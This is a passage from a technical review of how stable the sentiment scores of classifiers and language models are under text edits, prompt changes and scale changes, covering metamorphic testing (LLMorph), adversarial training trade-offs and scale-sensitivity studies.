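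Simple rules for negation also fail. One old rule reverses the sign of the score for whatever follows "not". It would score "not good" at −0.56 and "not very good" at −0.76, which makes the more polite phrase much harsher. Another rule subtracts a fixed amount, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that the right amount depends on the words. "Good" and "better" have similar scores, 0.556 and 0.486, but "never good" scored −0.542 and "never better" scored 0.666.

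Getting the order right is not enough either. A classifier that scored the four phrases at 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 on the same scale would pass a test of order, even though the "not" had barely affected its scores.

### Whether training for stability makes models miss real changes

Developers often make a model more stable by training it to keep its answer when a text changes slightly. If "slightly" means a small edit distance, "good" and "not good" count as almost the same text, and the model may learn to ignore "not". In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this problem with images. They made small changes that altered what people saw in a picture but stayed within the range where a model provably kept its answer, so the model was certain to misclassify the changed picture.

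Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in text. Their main task was inference rather than sentiment: a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They attacked BERT by replacing words with synonyms, which should not change the answer, and with antonyms, which usually should. An antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its old answer.

| Training method | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
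|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T (trains on successful attacks) | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER (trains on random synonym swaps) | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced (trains on synonyms and antonyms) | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER gave the most protection against synonyms but made BERT miss more antonyms. With RoBERTa, the increase in missed antonyms was larger, from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T achieved more than half of SAFER's gain with almost no increase in missed antonyms, so a classifier can become more stable without losing much sensitivity. SAFER's synonym lists may partly explain its result. Chen and colleagues took each word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, where opposites are often close together because they occur in similar sentences. Some of the swaps may therefore have trained BERT to treat a word and its opposite as synonyms.

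The balanced method trains the model to give a text and its synonym version similar internal representations, and to keep the antonym version's representation far from both. It protected against both attacks better than ordinary training did, but it protected against the synonym attack much less than SAFER did.

For sentiment, there is less evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested FreeLB, which trains a model to keep the correct label when its word vectors are changed in small, damaging ways. They measured accuracy on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had edited, where the label should stay the same, and on the reviews whose sentiment the experts had reversed.

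| Model | TextFooler edits | Reversed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| BERT with FreeLB | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| CLINE | 94.7% | 93.9% |

The FreeLB version of BERT was the only one to misclassify a reversed review that contains fond remarks about the Muppets but concludes that the film is "definitely not for knowledgeable adults like myself". Wang and colleagues suggest that FreeLB training led the model to treat the few negative remarks as noise.

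CLINE, the paper's own version of RoBERTa with extra training on synonyms and antonyms, improved on both tests. But on 488 reviews, FreeLB's losses amount to about ten reviews for BERT and two for RoBERTa, and CLINE's gain on reversed reviews is about four. The BERT results suggest a trade-off, but the RoBERTa results are too close to show one.

Training on reversed reviews can also lower accuracy on the originals. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, half of them revisions, it scored 95.1% on revisions and 88.5% on originals. When they used 3,400 unedited reviews instead, it scored 86.1% on revisions and 90.2% on originals. With more data, the loss disappeared. Adding the revisions to 19,000 originals left accuracy on originals at 93.2% and raised accuracy on revisions from 88.3% to 93.9%. Some of the gain may come from learning the crowd workers' style, because a separate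 BERT model could tell revisions from originals 77% of the time. But the half-revised training set also gave better results than the unedited one on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter texts, which those workers had not edited.

Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, also found that training on edits that change the label can help. With 2,500 training reviews per class, BERT scored 90.0% on ordinary IMDB reviews. Adding edits that kept the label gave at best 89.7%, while adding edits that changed it gave up to 90.9%. However, the most consistent gains across their datasets came from blending two texts and giving the result a proportional label, which is very different from inserting a "not".

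These experiments all count labels, so they could miss a graded score becoming less sensitive. If training for stability moved a model's score for "not good" from −0.40 to −0.10, the label would still be negative, but the score would distinguish a poor film from a mediocre one much less clearly.

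## Testing the numerical sentiment scores of language models

A test that compares only labels can't detect a change in score that doesn't cross a label boundary. Testing a graded score means comparing numbers, but few datasets give a correct score for every text, and hardly any also give one for the edited version. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking only how the model's scores for the original and edited texts compare.

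### Relations instead of correct answers

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the method to 1998, when Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it for ordinary software. A programmer may not know the square of 7,919, but does know that −7,919 has the same square. If a program returns different answers for the two numbers, at least one answer is wrong.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

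Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system under test and x₁ to xₙ are its inputs. If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs should satisfy the relation Rₒ. For a sentiment score, Rᵢ might be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁", and Rₒ might be "f(x₁) and f(x₂) differ by at most 0.1". The tester edits a text so that Rᵢ holds, has the model score both versions with the same prompt, and reports a violation if Rₒ does not hold.

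None of these steps requires knowing the correct score, so someone who has written one relation can apply it to a million unlabelled reviews. But a model can pass and still be wrong, as the program that always returns 0.5 would.

The relation can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a condition that any correct system must meet, but some published relations don't fit that definition. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, and their online *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems* lists 32 for sentiment analysis. Under one of these, swapping the phrases around a conjunction should leave the sentiment unchanged. But swapping the clauses around "but" can change which opinion sounds like the main one, so a good graded score might well violate this relation.

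Other relations in the collection suit graded scores better. Adding the same sentence to two reviews should not change which one is more positive. Adding positive sentences one by one should also make a text gradually more positive, which extends CheckList's directional tests from one step to several.

### LLMorph's results

Cho and colleagues built 36 of the relations into a tool called LLMorph. They tested a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, Llama 3.1 70B, and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral 8x7B. They sampled 1,000 texts for each of four tasks: sentiment analysis, inference, question answering and relation extraction (stating how two things in a text are related). The sentiment texts came from SST-2 and averaged 19 words. The models had to rate each one with a number.

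Simple programs made the mechanical edits, such as keyboard mistakes. Hermes 2 made the harder ones, such as paraphrases, although it was also one of the models being tested. This doesn't seem to have given it an advantage, since it failed 21% of all tests, compared with 18% for Llama and 14% for GPT-4.

The models failed 25% of the sentiment tests, 17% of the inference tests, 12% of the question-answering tests and 32% of the relation-extraction tests. The table gives the rates for some of the relations, averaged over the three models.

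| Change to the text | Required result | Tasks | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same text again) | same | all four | 10% |
| Insert a word | same | all four | 17% |
| Paraphrase | same | all four | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | same | all four | 19% |
| Make keyboard mistakes | same | all four | 21% |
| Add a negation | different | all four | 27% |
| Change a full stop to an exclamation mark | stronger | sentiment only | 13% |
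| Add emphasising adverbs | stronger | sentiment only | 14% |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | stronger | sentiment only | 21% |

The three sentiment-only relations require the score to change rather than stay the same. A violation presumably means that the score moved towards neutral. If an unchanged score also counted as a violation, the rate for exclamation marks would probably be far higher than 13%, because models often give "A dull film." and "A dull film!" the same score. Some violations may be reasonable, since capitals or an exclamation mark can make praise sound sarcastic.

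The overall 25% also combines different kinds of failure. Cho and colleagues applied 25 of the relations to sentiment, with about 3,000 tests for each. Nineteen require the score to stay the same, three require it to get stronger, and three require it to change after an edit that adds a negation, inserts antonyms or removes keywords. Ignoring a "not" therefore counts towards the same total as overreacting to a misspelling.

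The nineteen relations that test stability, where an edit should leave the sentiment score unchanged, must have had an average violation rate between about 15% and 30%. An average of 25% over all 25 relations means that the individual rates add up to about 625 percentage points, and the three "stronger" relations contribute 48 of these. If the three relations that require a change never failed, the nineteen would average (625 − 48) / 19, or about 30%. If those three always failed, the nineteen would average (625 − 48 − 300) / 19, or about 15%.

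Cho and colleagues also compared the models' answers for the unedited texts with the human labels in the datasets. For sentiment, the original answer was right in about 81% of tests. The violation rate was about 27% where the original answer was right and about 28% where it was wrong. The stability of a score therefore did not indicate whether the model had judged the original review correctly.

### When a difference counts as a violation

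A violation rate for numerical scores depends on how far apart two scores must be to count as different. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a separate paper on the tool, gives this threshold, stating that the program compares numbers directly "with a 0.1 error window". Neither paper gives the end points of the sentiment scale, so the window could be a tenth of the scale if it runs from 0 to 1, or a twentieth if it runs from −1 to 1.

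Language models also tend to give scores in steps about as wide as the window. *Mamba Outpaces Reformer in Stock Prediction with Sentiments from Top Ten LLMs* (2025) shows sample sentiment scores that ten models gave to news articles on a scale from 0 to 1. Most are multiples of 0.1, with an occasional 0.75 or 0.85. If the models in the LLMorph study used the same steps, the smallest possible shift would often fall exactly on the edge of the window.

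Suppose an edit leaves 60 of 100 scores unchanged, moves 20 by 0.1, moves 12 by 0.2 and moves 8 by more than that. The violation rate is 20% if a shift of exactly 0.1 is allowed and 40% if it isn't. Rounding error can also produce a rate between the two. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.8 − 0.7 comes out slightly above 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.6 slightly below it, so a program that simply compared the result with 0.1 would count the first shift as a violation but not the second.

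Finer scores would reduce this problem. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes averaging the points on a scale, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If a model gives 0.7 a probability of 55% and 0.8 a probability of 45%, the weighted score is 0.745. If an edit swaps the two probabilities, the weighted score rises to 0.755, while the number the model writes jumps from 0.7 to 0.8.

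The threshold also makes it risky to rank the four tasks by their violation rates. An inference model picks one of three answers, and a small change in its probabilities usually leaves that answer the same. LLMorph compares free-text answers with a separate similarity model and counts two answers as the same if they score above 0.8. Sentiment scores may have a higher violation rate than inference partly because a numerical score can take more than three values.

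### "Great" and "superb"

Cho and colleagues point out that expecting the same output after replacing a word with a synonym can be sound for one task and doubtful for another. "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" should get the same answer. But if "The movie was great" becomes "The movie was superb", a higher sentiment score may be correct.

Suppose readers would rate the two sentences 0.75 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that matched these ratings exactly would violate the synonym relation, because the difference of 0.15 is outside the window, while a model that gave both sentences 0.8 would pass. With graded scores, the relation would then penalize the more accurate model.

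The "stronger" relation, used for emphasising adverbs, is too loose because it requires a change in the right direction but not of a particular size. If a model scores "good" at 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, it passes whether it scores "very good" at 0.51 or 1.00. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) cites a 1959 survey by Cliff in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" acted as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity. Such multipliers would allow a stricter test. If readers' ratings showed that "very" multiplied intensity by 1.3, the same model should score "very good" at about 0.65.

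### False alarms

Three of the researchers read 967 violations from all four tasks to find out how many were real faults, and judged that 62% were. The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. In one question about Chile, the program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which even a person might fail to recognize.

The sample contained up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. The 62% is therefore not the share of all violations that were real, and multiplying it by the 25% for sentiment would not give the true rate of faults. False alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the task and relation. Comparing two sentiment scores is easier than deciding whether two free-text answers mean the same, so false alarms for sentiment come mainly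 from faulty edits and from cases like "great" and "superb", where the relation itself is too strict.

### Repeated runs

Cho and colleagues also reran each of the 99,099 failed tests from all four tasks nine more times with the same pair of texts. Of these tests, 28% failed all ten times, 62% failed at least six times, and 8% never failed again. The researchers conclude that randomness in the models is not a major concern.

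This is true of the total but not of the individual failures. Averaged over the published distribution, tests that failed once failed again in about 61% of the later runs. If all runs are alike, the overall failure rate of 18% should stay about the same in a second full run, but about two in five of the failures would come from tests that had passed the first time. A developer can rely on one run to learn how often a model fails, but not to learn whether it treats a particular review inconsistently.

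The models violated the relation with no edit, which gives them the same text twice, in 10% of tests. When LLMorph inserted a word, the figure was 17%, over what appears to be the same mix of tasks. Much of the apparent effect of inserting a word may therefore be run-to-run variation. The 10% covers all four tasks, and free-text answers probably vary more than numbers, so the figure for sentiment alone could be lower. But GPT-4o's scores for a single review ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, so many pairs of those runs would also violate the no-edit relation.

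Keeping only the failures that occur in every run would be a poor filter, because it would keep 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty edits but only 21% of the real faults. If an edit has changed the meaning of a text, a good model will respond to the new meaning in every run, so the false alarm will recur.

### What a violation count implies for L

Local stability can itself be written as a metamorphic relation:

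d(x₁, x₂) ≤ δ ⇒ |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ Lδ

LLMorph fixes the right-hand side at 0.1 but doesn't measure the semantic distance d. A limit of 0.1 would correspond to L = 2 for a paraphrase at a distance of 0.05 from the original, and to L = 10 for a misspelling at a distance of 0.01. The tool therefore allows a much larger L for edits that hardly affect the meaning, where scores should be most stable.

A single violation gives a lower bound on L, since a shift of more than 0.1 at distance d means that L must be more than 0.1/d, provided the shift is not just noise. The share of violations gives no further information about L. A model whose scores all shifted by 0.09 would have no violations. If a quarter of its scores shifted and the rest stayed the same, the rate would be 25% whether those shifts were 0.11 or 0.9. The LLMorph results make it unlikely that these three models had a small L for ordinary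 edits to short reviews, but they don't show whether the typical shift was slightly or far above 0.1.

The results may also be a poor guide to current models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading to a newer model in the same family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. The essays were unedited, so this does not measure stability under edits, but it shows how much models can change between versions. The test texts were also short. One changed word is about a twentieth of a typical SST-2 sentence but less than a hundredth of a full film review, so scores might shift less on longer texts. On the other hand, SST-2 is public, and Cho and colleagues suspect that it had been in the training data, because the models sometimes responded surprisingly well to badly garbled texts.

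Terragni suggests that a company choose five to ten relations that suit its own system, run them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watch for a rise in the violation rate. False alarms from faulty edits matter less here, because the same edits cause them before and after the change. A rise wouldn't show what had gone wrong, though, since the cause could be in the prompt or anywhere in the model's billions of parameters.

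### Tests that report the shift itself

It is hard to find published tests that measure how much a current language model's sentiment scores shift under edits that people have checked. The closest recent experiment uses an older type of classifier. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) edited about 200 short reviews, ran them through DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, and reported both the labels and the change in the classifier's confidence.

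| Edit | Labels | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 100.0% unchanged | 0.0011 |
| Add typing errors | 98.5% unchanged | 0.0045 |
| Change the word order | 96.5% unchanged | 0.0005 |
| Add a negation | 28.5% changed | 0.0145 |

The reported confidence, like GPT-3.5's stated confidence, can stay steady when a label flips, so very small changes in it don't show that the sentiment scores barely shifted. Changing the word order flipped about seven of the 200 labels. If each of those reviews went from 90% positive to 90% negative, the probability of "positive" would fall by 0.8 with no change in confidence. Averaged over the 200 reviews, those flips alone would shift the probability by 0.028, more than fifty times the reported change in confidence.

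The synonym result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the program took its synonyms from a fixed list and reviews without any of the listed words may have stayed the same. Karanam and Bhargav also treat "good" and "great" as synonyms, which is reasonable for a label but not for a graded score. Their result for typing errors is more useful: only 1.5% of labels changed, which is much closer to the 4% that Otmakhova and colleagues found for BERT than to the drops of 14 to 17 points in Moradi and Samwald's experiment.

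The low figure for negation suggests that the classifier often ignored negation, but even a perfect classifier might not have scored 100%, since people changed their labels for only 53% of Otmakhova and colleagues' negated sentences. Karanam and Bhargav used simple templates to insert their negations, some of which may also have left the overall sentiment unchanged.

Language models that grade written answers provide some indirect evidence about the stability of sentiment scores. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), spelling errors noticeably affected the scores only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that paraphrasing the answers barely affected how well the grades matched the correct ones. Typing errors made the grades less accurate, and synonyms reduced accuracy the most, though some of the synonyms changed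 the meaning or broke the grammar. Grades depend mainly on what an answer claims, whereas sentiment scores depend heavily on tone, so a paraphrase that doesn't affect an exam grade could still change a review's sentiment score.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) directly reports shifts in models' scores and compares them with shifts in people's scores. The researchers reworded short scenarios and measured how far the ratings moved on average. These were not sentiment ratings, and the rewording was not meant to preserve meaning.

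| Rater | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.18 |
| Centaur (a fine-tuned version of Llama) | 1.25 |
| People | 2.20 |

People changed their ratings because the scenarios had changed, but a test that required equal ratings would rank people as the least stable of the five and GPT-4 as the most stable. GPT-4's ratings moved by 1.78 points less than people's on average, so its response to the new wording must have differed from theirs by at least that much on average. LLMorph has no such human comparison for sentiment, so it counts a shift of 0.2 after a paraphrase as a violation whether or not readers would have changed their ratings by the same amount.

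## The same text scored with a different scale or instruction

LLMorph edited the text under a fixed prompt, but one can also edit the prompt and leave the text unchanged. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, which has no prompt, a prompted model gives a score f(x, p) that depends on both the text x and the instruction p. If only p changes, the distance between the texts is zero, so under local stability the score should not change at all.

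Researchers use many different instructions. Some researchers ask for a sentiment score from −1 to 1, others for one from 1 to 5 or 0 to 10, and they then compare their results as if the scale made no difference.

### Sixteen scales for the same reviews

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested this on five recent models: GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash. The models scored 5,000 film reviews for sentiment, 1,700 news sentences for political leaning and 5,000 online comments for toxicity.

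The scales differed in three features. Each was either continuous, allowing decimals, or ordinal, with whole numbers only. Each had a range of 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Each was also either signed, with zero in the middle, or unsigned. For example, a signed 5-point scale runs from −2 to 2, and an unsigned one from 1 to 5. This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 scales. Jo and colleagues compared only the 40 pairs of scales that differ in a single feature.

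To compare scores from different scales, they converted each one to a number between 0 and 1:

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Here r is the score the model wrote, and a and b are the lowest and highest points of the scale. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. The equivalent on a scale from −10 to 10 is 5, since (5 + 10) / 20 is also 0.75. (These two scales differ in both range and sign, so they are not one of the 40 pairs, but the conversion works the same way.)

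The first measure is the mean score shift when the scale is changed instead of the text. For the second, Jo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds (negative, neutral and positive for sentiment) and counted the texts that moved to a different third.

The table gives the results averaged over all tasks and models.

| Feature changed | Pairs of scales | Average shift | Texts that changed category |
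|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous or ordinal | 8 | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 24 | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 8 | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 and changed the category of about 20% of texts. Sentiment scores were the most stable. They had the smallest average shift, and only 8% to 10% of the film reviews changed category, compared with 13% to 15% of the political sentences and 29% to 40% of the comments rated for toxicity.

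Toxicity raises the averages because of the scales with negative numbers. On these, the models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", although the lowest number had that meaning. If a harmless comment gets 0 on a scale from −10 to 10, its score converts to 0.5, which counts as moderately toxic, whereas 0 on a scale from 0 to 20 converts to 0. Sentiment has a natural neutral point, so a zero in the middle of the scale doesn't cause this confusion.

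The film reviews were also mostly clear-cut, with the models placing only 8% to 27% of them in the neutral third, depending on the scale. Texts far from a boundary rarely change category, so a set of lukewarm reviews might have changed category more often. Even with these reviews, the choice of scale could have more than tripled the number counted as neutral.

### How much of the shift is rounding

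Some of the change in score is unavoidable. A model that would give a review 0.6 on a continuous scale from −1 to 1 must give it 0 or 1 if only whole numbers are allowed. Even rounding to 1, the nearer value, moves the score from 0.80 to 1 when both are converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

If converted scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to a 3-point scale would shift them by 0.125 on average. Jo and colleagues measured a shift of 0.146 between continuous and ordinal 3-point scales, so rounding could account for most of it. On a 21-point scale, rounding would cause an average shift of only 0.0125, but the measured shift was 0.078.

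Rounding explains even fewer of the category changes on long scales. Under the same assumption, it would change the category of about 17% of texts on a 3-point scale and under 2% on a 21-point scale, but the measured share was between 18% and 20% at every scale length.

The instructions for the longer ordinal scales also named intermediate steps, such as "slightly positive", so the wording may have affected the scores too. The clearest evidence therefore comes from changing the range of a continuous scale, which requires no rounding. Averaged over the three tasks, changing the range moved scores by 0.068 and changed the category of 14.9% of texts.

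A change of scale matters less to someone who only wants to rank reviews. If a new scale raised every score by 0.10, the ranking would stay the same. The models' sentiment scores had a rank correlation of between 0.87 and 0.95 with the average ratings of 20 people, and the correlation was lowest on the 3-point ordinal scales, at 0.87 to 0.90. Comparing scores from different scales can mislead, as can applying a cutoff chosen on one scale to scores from another.

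### Rubrics and longer reasoning

Vague instructions could be to blame, so Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a detailed rubric. For sentiment, the models first scored a review's verdict on the film, its emotional tone, the strength of its language and whether it recommended the film, and then gave an overall score.

The rubric made almost no difference. For each feature of the scale, both measures stayed within 0.007 of their values without the rubric, and slightly more film reviews changed category with it. This suggests that the problem lies in turning a judgment into a number, not in deciding what to judge. But random variation would also remain with a rubric, so the result doesn't prove that the scale caused the shifts.

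Longer reasoning helped a little. When the three open models moved from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting, the average shift fell by between 0.006 and 0.016. The share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for a change of sign and by 1.1 points for a change between continuous and ordinal scales, but it did not fall measurably for a change of range. For Qwen3.8, the share affected by a change of range rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

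### Scores that bunch on a few values

The models in this experiment favored whole numbers and the midpoint of the scale. Other studies have found the same pattern outside sentiment tasks. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), language models acting as judges could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only 33 to 37 of them. Four scores (45, 65, 75 and 85) made up 70% of a DeepSeek model's scores. Because some scores were more common than others, the judges' scores were only as varied as 9 to 12 equally common values would be. Two items picked at random would get the same score 10% to 14% of the time.

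*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 essays from a Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps and gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent, so the model had apparently read the essays properly.

Bunching may come partly from models' training text. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* notes that in one large training corpus, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about 1 million times each.

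When a model's scores bunch at a few values, small differences between two scores are hard to interpret. Suppose a model always picks the nearest of 45, 65, 75 and 85. If an edit lowers a review's positivity from 71 to 69, the score falls from 75 to 65, five times the correct change. If another edit lowers it from 79 to 71, the score stays at 75 despite the 8-point drop. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence of stability, and a 10-point shift may result from a very small change in positivity.

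Rounding distorts averages over many texts less than it distorts individual scores. Suppose scores come in steps of 10 and an edit lowers the correct value of every text by 2. If the texts are spread evenly, one in five will cross a rounding point and drop by 10, so the average drop is still 2. But local stability is a condition on each pair of original and edited texts, so a stable average doesn't show that it holds.

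Probability-weighted averages give finer scores only if the model spreads its probability over several scores. When Llama models rated how afraid people were of immigration, the 70-billion-parameter version put more probability on its most likely score than the 8-billion-parameter version did, so averaging smoothed its scores less. Another way to get finer scores is to ask the model which of two texts is more positive and compute scores from many such comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs* found that this worked better than asking for a number directly, but not as well as weighted averages.

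### Label order and wording in emotion recognition

Instructions for emotion classification usually include a list of labels, which can also vary. In *Revise, Reason, and Recognize* (2024), Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters labelled lines of recorded dialogue as angry, happy, neutral or sad with 44.5% accuracy. Replacing "Predict" with "Select" in the instruction reduced accuracy to 41.1%, and reordering the labels as happy, neutral, angry, sad reduced it to 40.9%.

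That model dates from 2023 and was not much better than guessing, which would give about 25%. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) tried five orders of six emotion labels with Claude 3, a stronger model of the period, and accuracy stayed very close to 54.2%, though the individual answers may have varied more. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition* (2025) used images instead of text and found that listing the negative emotions first lowered every tested model's performance.

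The names of the labels matter as well as their order. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a language model sort the outcomes of astronomy research questions into categories. Agreement between two runs of the same prompt was 0.91 or higher on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.68 with a reworded prompt, and to 0.57 when codes such as L1 and L2 replaced the category names but the definitions stayed the same. The model had evidently relied on associations that the names carried and the definitions did not. This could well happen with emotions too, since "grief" and "sadness" have associations that a short definition doesn't capture.

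### People who get the same instructions

People disagree about which emotion a text expresses, which could explain why a model gives varied answers to a single prompt. "The dog ran towards me" could express joy or fear, so a model that gives each answer half the time may reflect how people read the sentence. But this disagreement can't explain why the model's answers change when someone reorders the labels, unless people's answers change as well.

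Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same altered instructions to people and to five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to choose one of 13 labels (12 emotions and "no-emotion"). Each model answered 100 times per text and instruction. Ten people answered for a smaller set of texts and instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of the instructions for the same task.

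Some changes renamed the labels, such as "grief" for "sadness" and "terror" for "fear". Others misspelled them ("sadnes", "feer"), changed their order, added definitions or asked for careful answers. Li and colleagues measured how much each change shifted the distribution of answers.

New label sets strongly affected both people and models. This is partly reasonable, since "terror" is stronger than "fear" and doesn't fit every text that "fear" does. Typing errors and reversed label order affected models more than people, while a request to be careful had a much larger effect on people.

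Some of the changes also affected people, though less than they affected models. Misspelled labels significantly changed which emotions people chose, and reversing the labels significantly changed their ratings of offensiveness, but shuffling the emotion labels had no detectable effect. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat all answers as independent even though each person labelled about 20 texts.

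People's answers moved by an average of 0.32 on the study's measure of divergence, compared with 0.22 for the models. People may seem less stable partly because their figure comes from groups of ten answers, while the models' comes from sets of 100. If two labels fit a text equally well, chance alone will make the share choosing one of them differ by about 18 percentage points on average between two groups of ten people, and by about 6 between two sets of 100 model answers.

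The divergence hardly varied from one change to another for people (standard deviation 0.03), but it varied much more for the models (0.14). Most of the human divergence was therefore probably noise that was present whatever the instruction, while the models' answers depended heavily on which change was made.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a larger gap on tasks such as grading answers and judging dialogue. They wrote five versions of each instruction, and people confirmed that the versions asked for much the same thing. Agreement between a model's judgments under different versions averaged 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, compared with 0.89 when the model repeated a single version. People working from the same versions reached 0.80. The models were less consistent on subjective questions, such as whether a reply was interesting, than on whether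 the evidence supported an answer. The study didn't include sentiment rating, which is closer to the subjective questions.

Changes of scale affect people's ratings too. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 12 people and six models rated the same material on several scales. Agreement between people and models varied with the scale and was highest on the 0 to 5 scale.

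The claim that instability only reflects human disagreement is partly right for new labels and perhaps for new scales, but mostly wrong for typing errors and label order. To find out how much of the shift in sentiment scores would also appear in human ratings, researchers would have to ask people to rate the same film reviews on several of the 16 scales.

### Variation when nothing changes

Jo and colleagues did not check how much scores change when the same text is scored twice on the same scale. They sampled the three open models at temperature 1, so some of the measured shift is almost certainly run-to-run variation. Studies that repeated the same prompt give some idea of how much.

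*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* reports the most reassuring figures. In it, a model inferred from written feedback how people would rate an experience. The rating was identical in all three runs for 80.9% of the texts. Ratings matched in 87% of pairs of runs, and nearly all the other pairs differed by one point, so the mean shift was about 0.13 points. The scale is ten points long, so this shift is 0.013 of its length, far below the 0.10 that Jo and colleagues found.

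Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, compared repeating a prompt with rewording it. In one of their twelve tasks, they had GPT-3.5 label the tone of *New York Times* articles as positive, negative or neutral. They first ran one prompt 30 times at a low temperature, then used another program to paraphrase it more and more loosely. Repeated runs agreed well for most of the twelve tasks. With reworded prompts, agreement on the tone of the news fell below 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha or fluctuated widely, even while the rewordings were still fairly close to the original. The wording of the prompt therefore seems to matter more than random variation between runs for this kind of label, at least with an old model.

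Chance can still have a large effect, as shown by GPT-4o's repeated scores for one restaurant review and the reruns of failed metamorphic tests. Setting the temperature to zero only partly solves this. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did so on judging tasks, the share of changed verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Stable averages can also hide unstable individual results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged test in which a model judged answers to a set of prompts. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts. The paper then compared every change of instruction with such a rerun. Asking the judge for only a label, for example, changed the outcome for a further 28.2% of prompts. The same comparison would show how much of the 0.10 shift comes from the scale, and it would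 require only a second set of scores on each of the 16 scales.

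## Training for stability and proving bounds on it

A developer can try to make a classifier more stable under harmless edits by training it on such edits or averaging its scores over several versions of a text. Testing the classifier again shows whether its scores change less, but only for the edits tested. A proof can cover every edit in a defined set, including edits nobody has tried. So far, such proofs cover narrow sets of edits, and those that hold with certainty work mainly for small networks with older designs.

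### Training on altered copies

The simplest method is to add edited copies of the training texts, each with the label of its original. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on IMDB film reviews in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). They allowed each word up to eight near-synonyms and added four copies of every review with randomly chosen replacements. When they attacked a convolutional network trained this way with the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, it labelled 35.2% of reviews correctly, compared with 7.9% after ordinary training.

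Training on more copies of each review didn't solve the problem, even with 64 per review. The median review has about 10³¹ possible combinations of replacements, so training can cover only a negligible fraction of them. Low confidence didn't identify the vulnerable reviews either. In 87% of the reviews on which the attack succeeded, the network had given the correct label a probability above 70% before any words were replaced.

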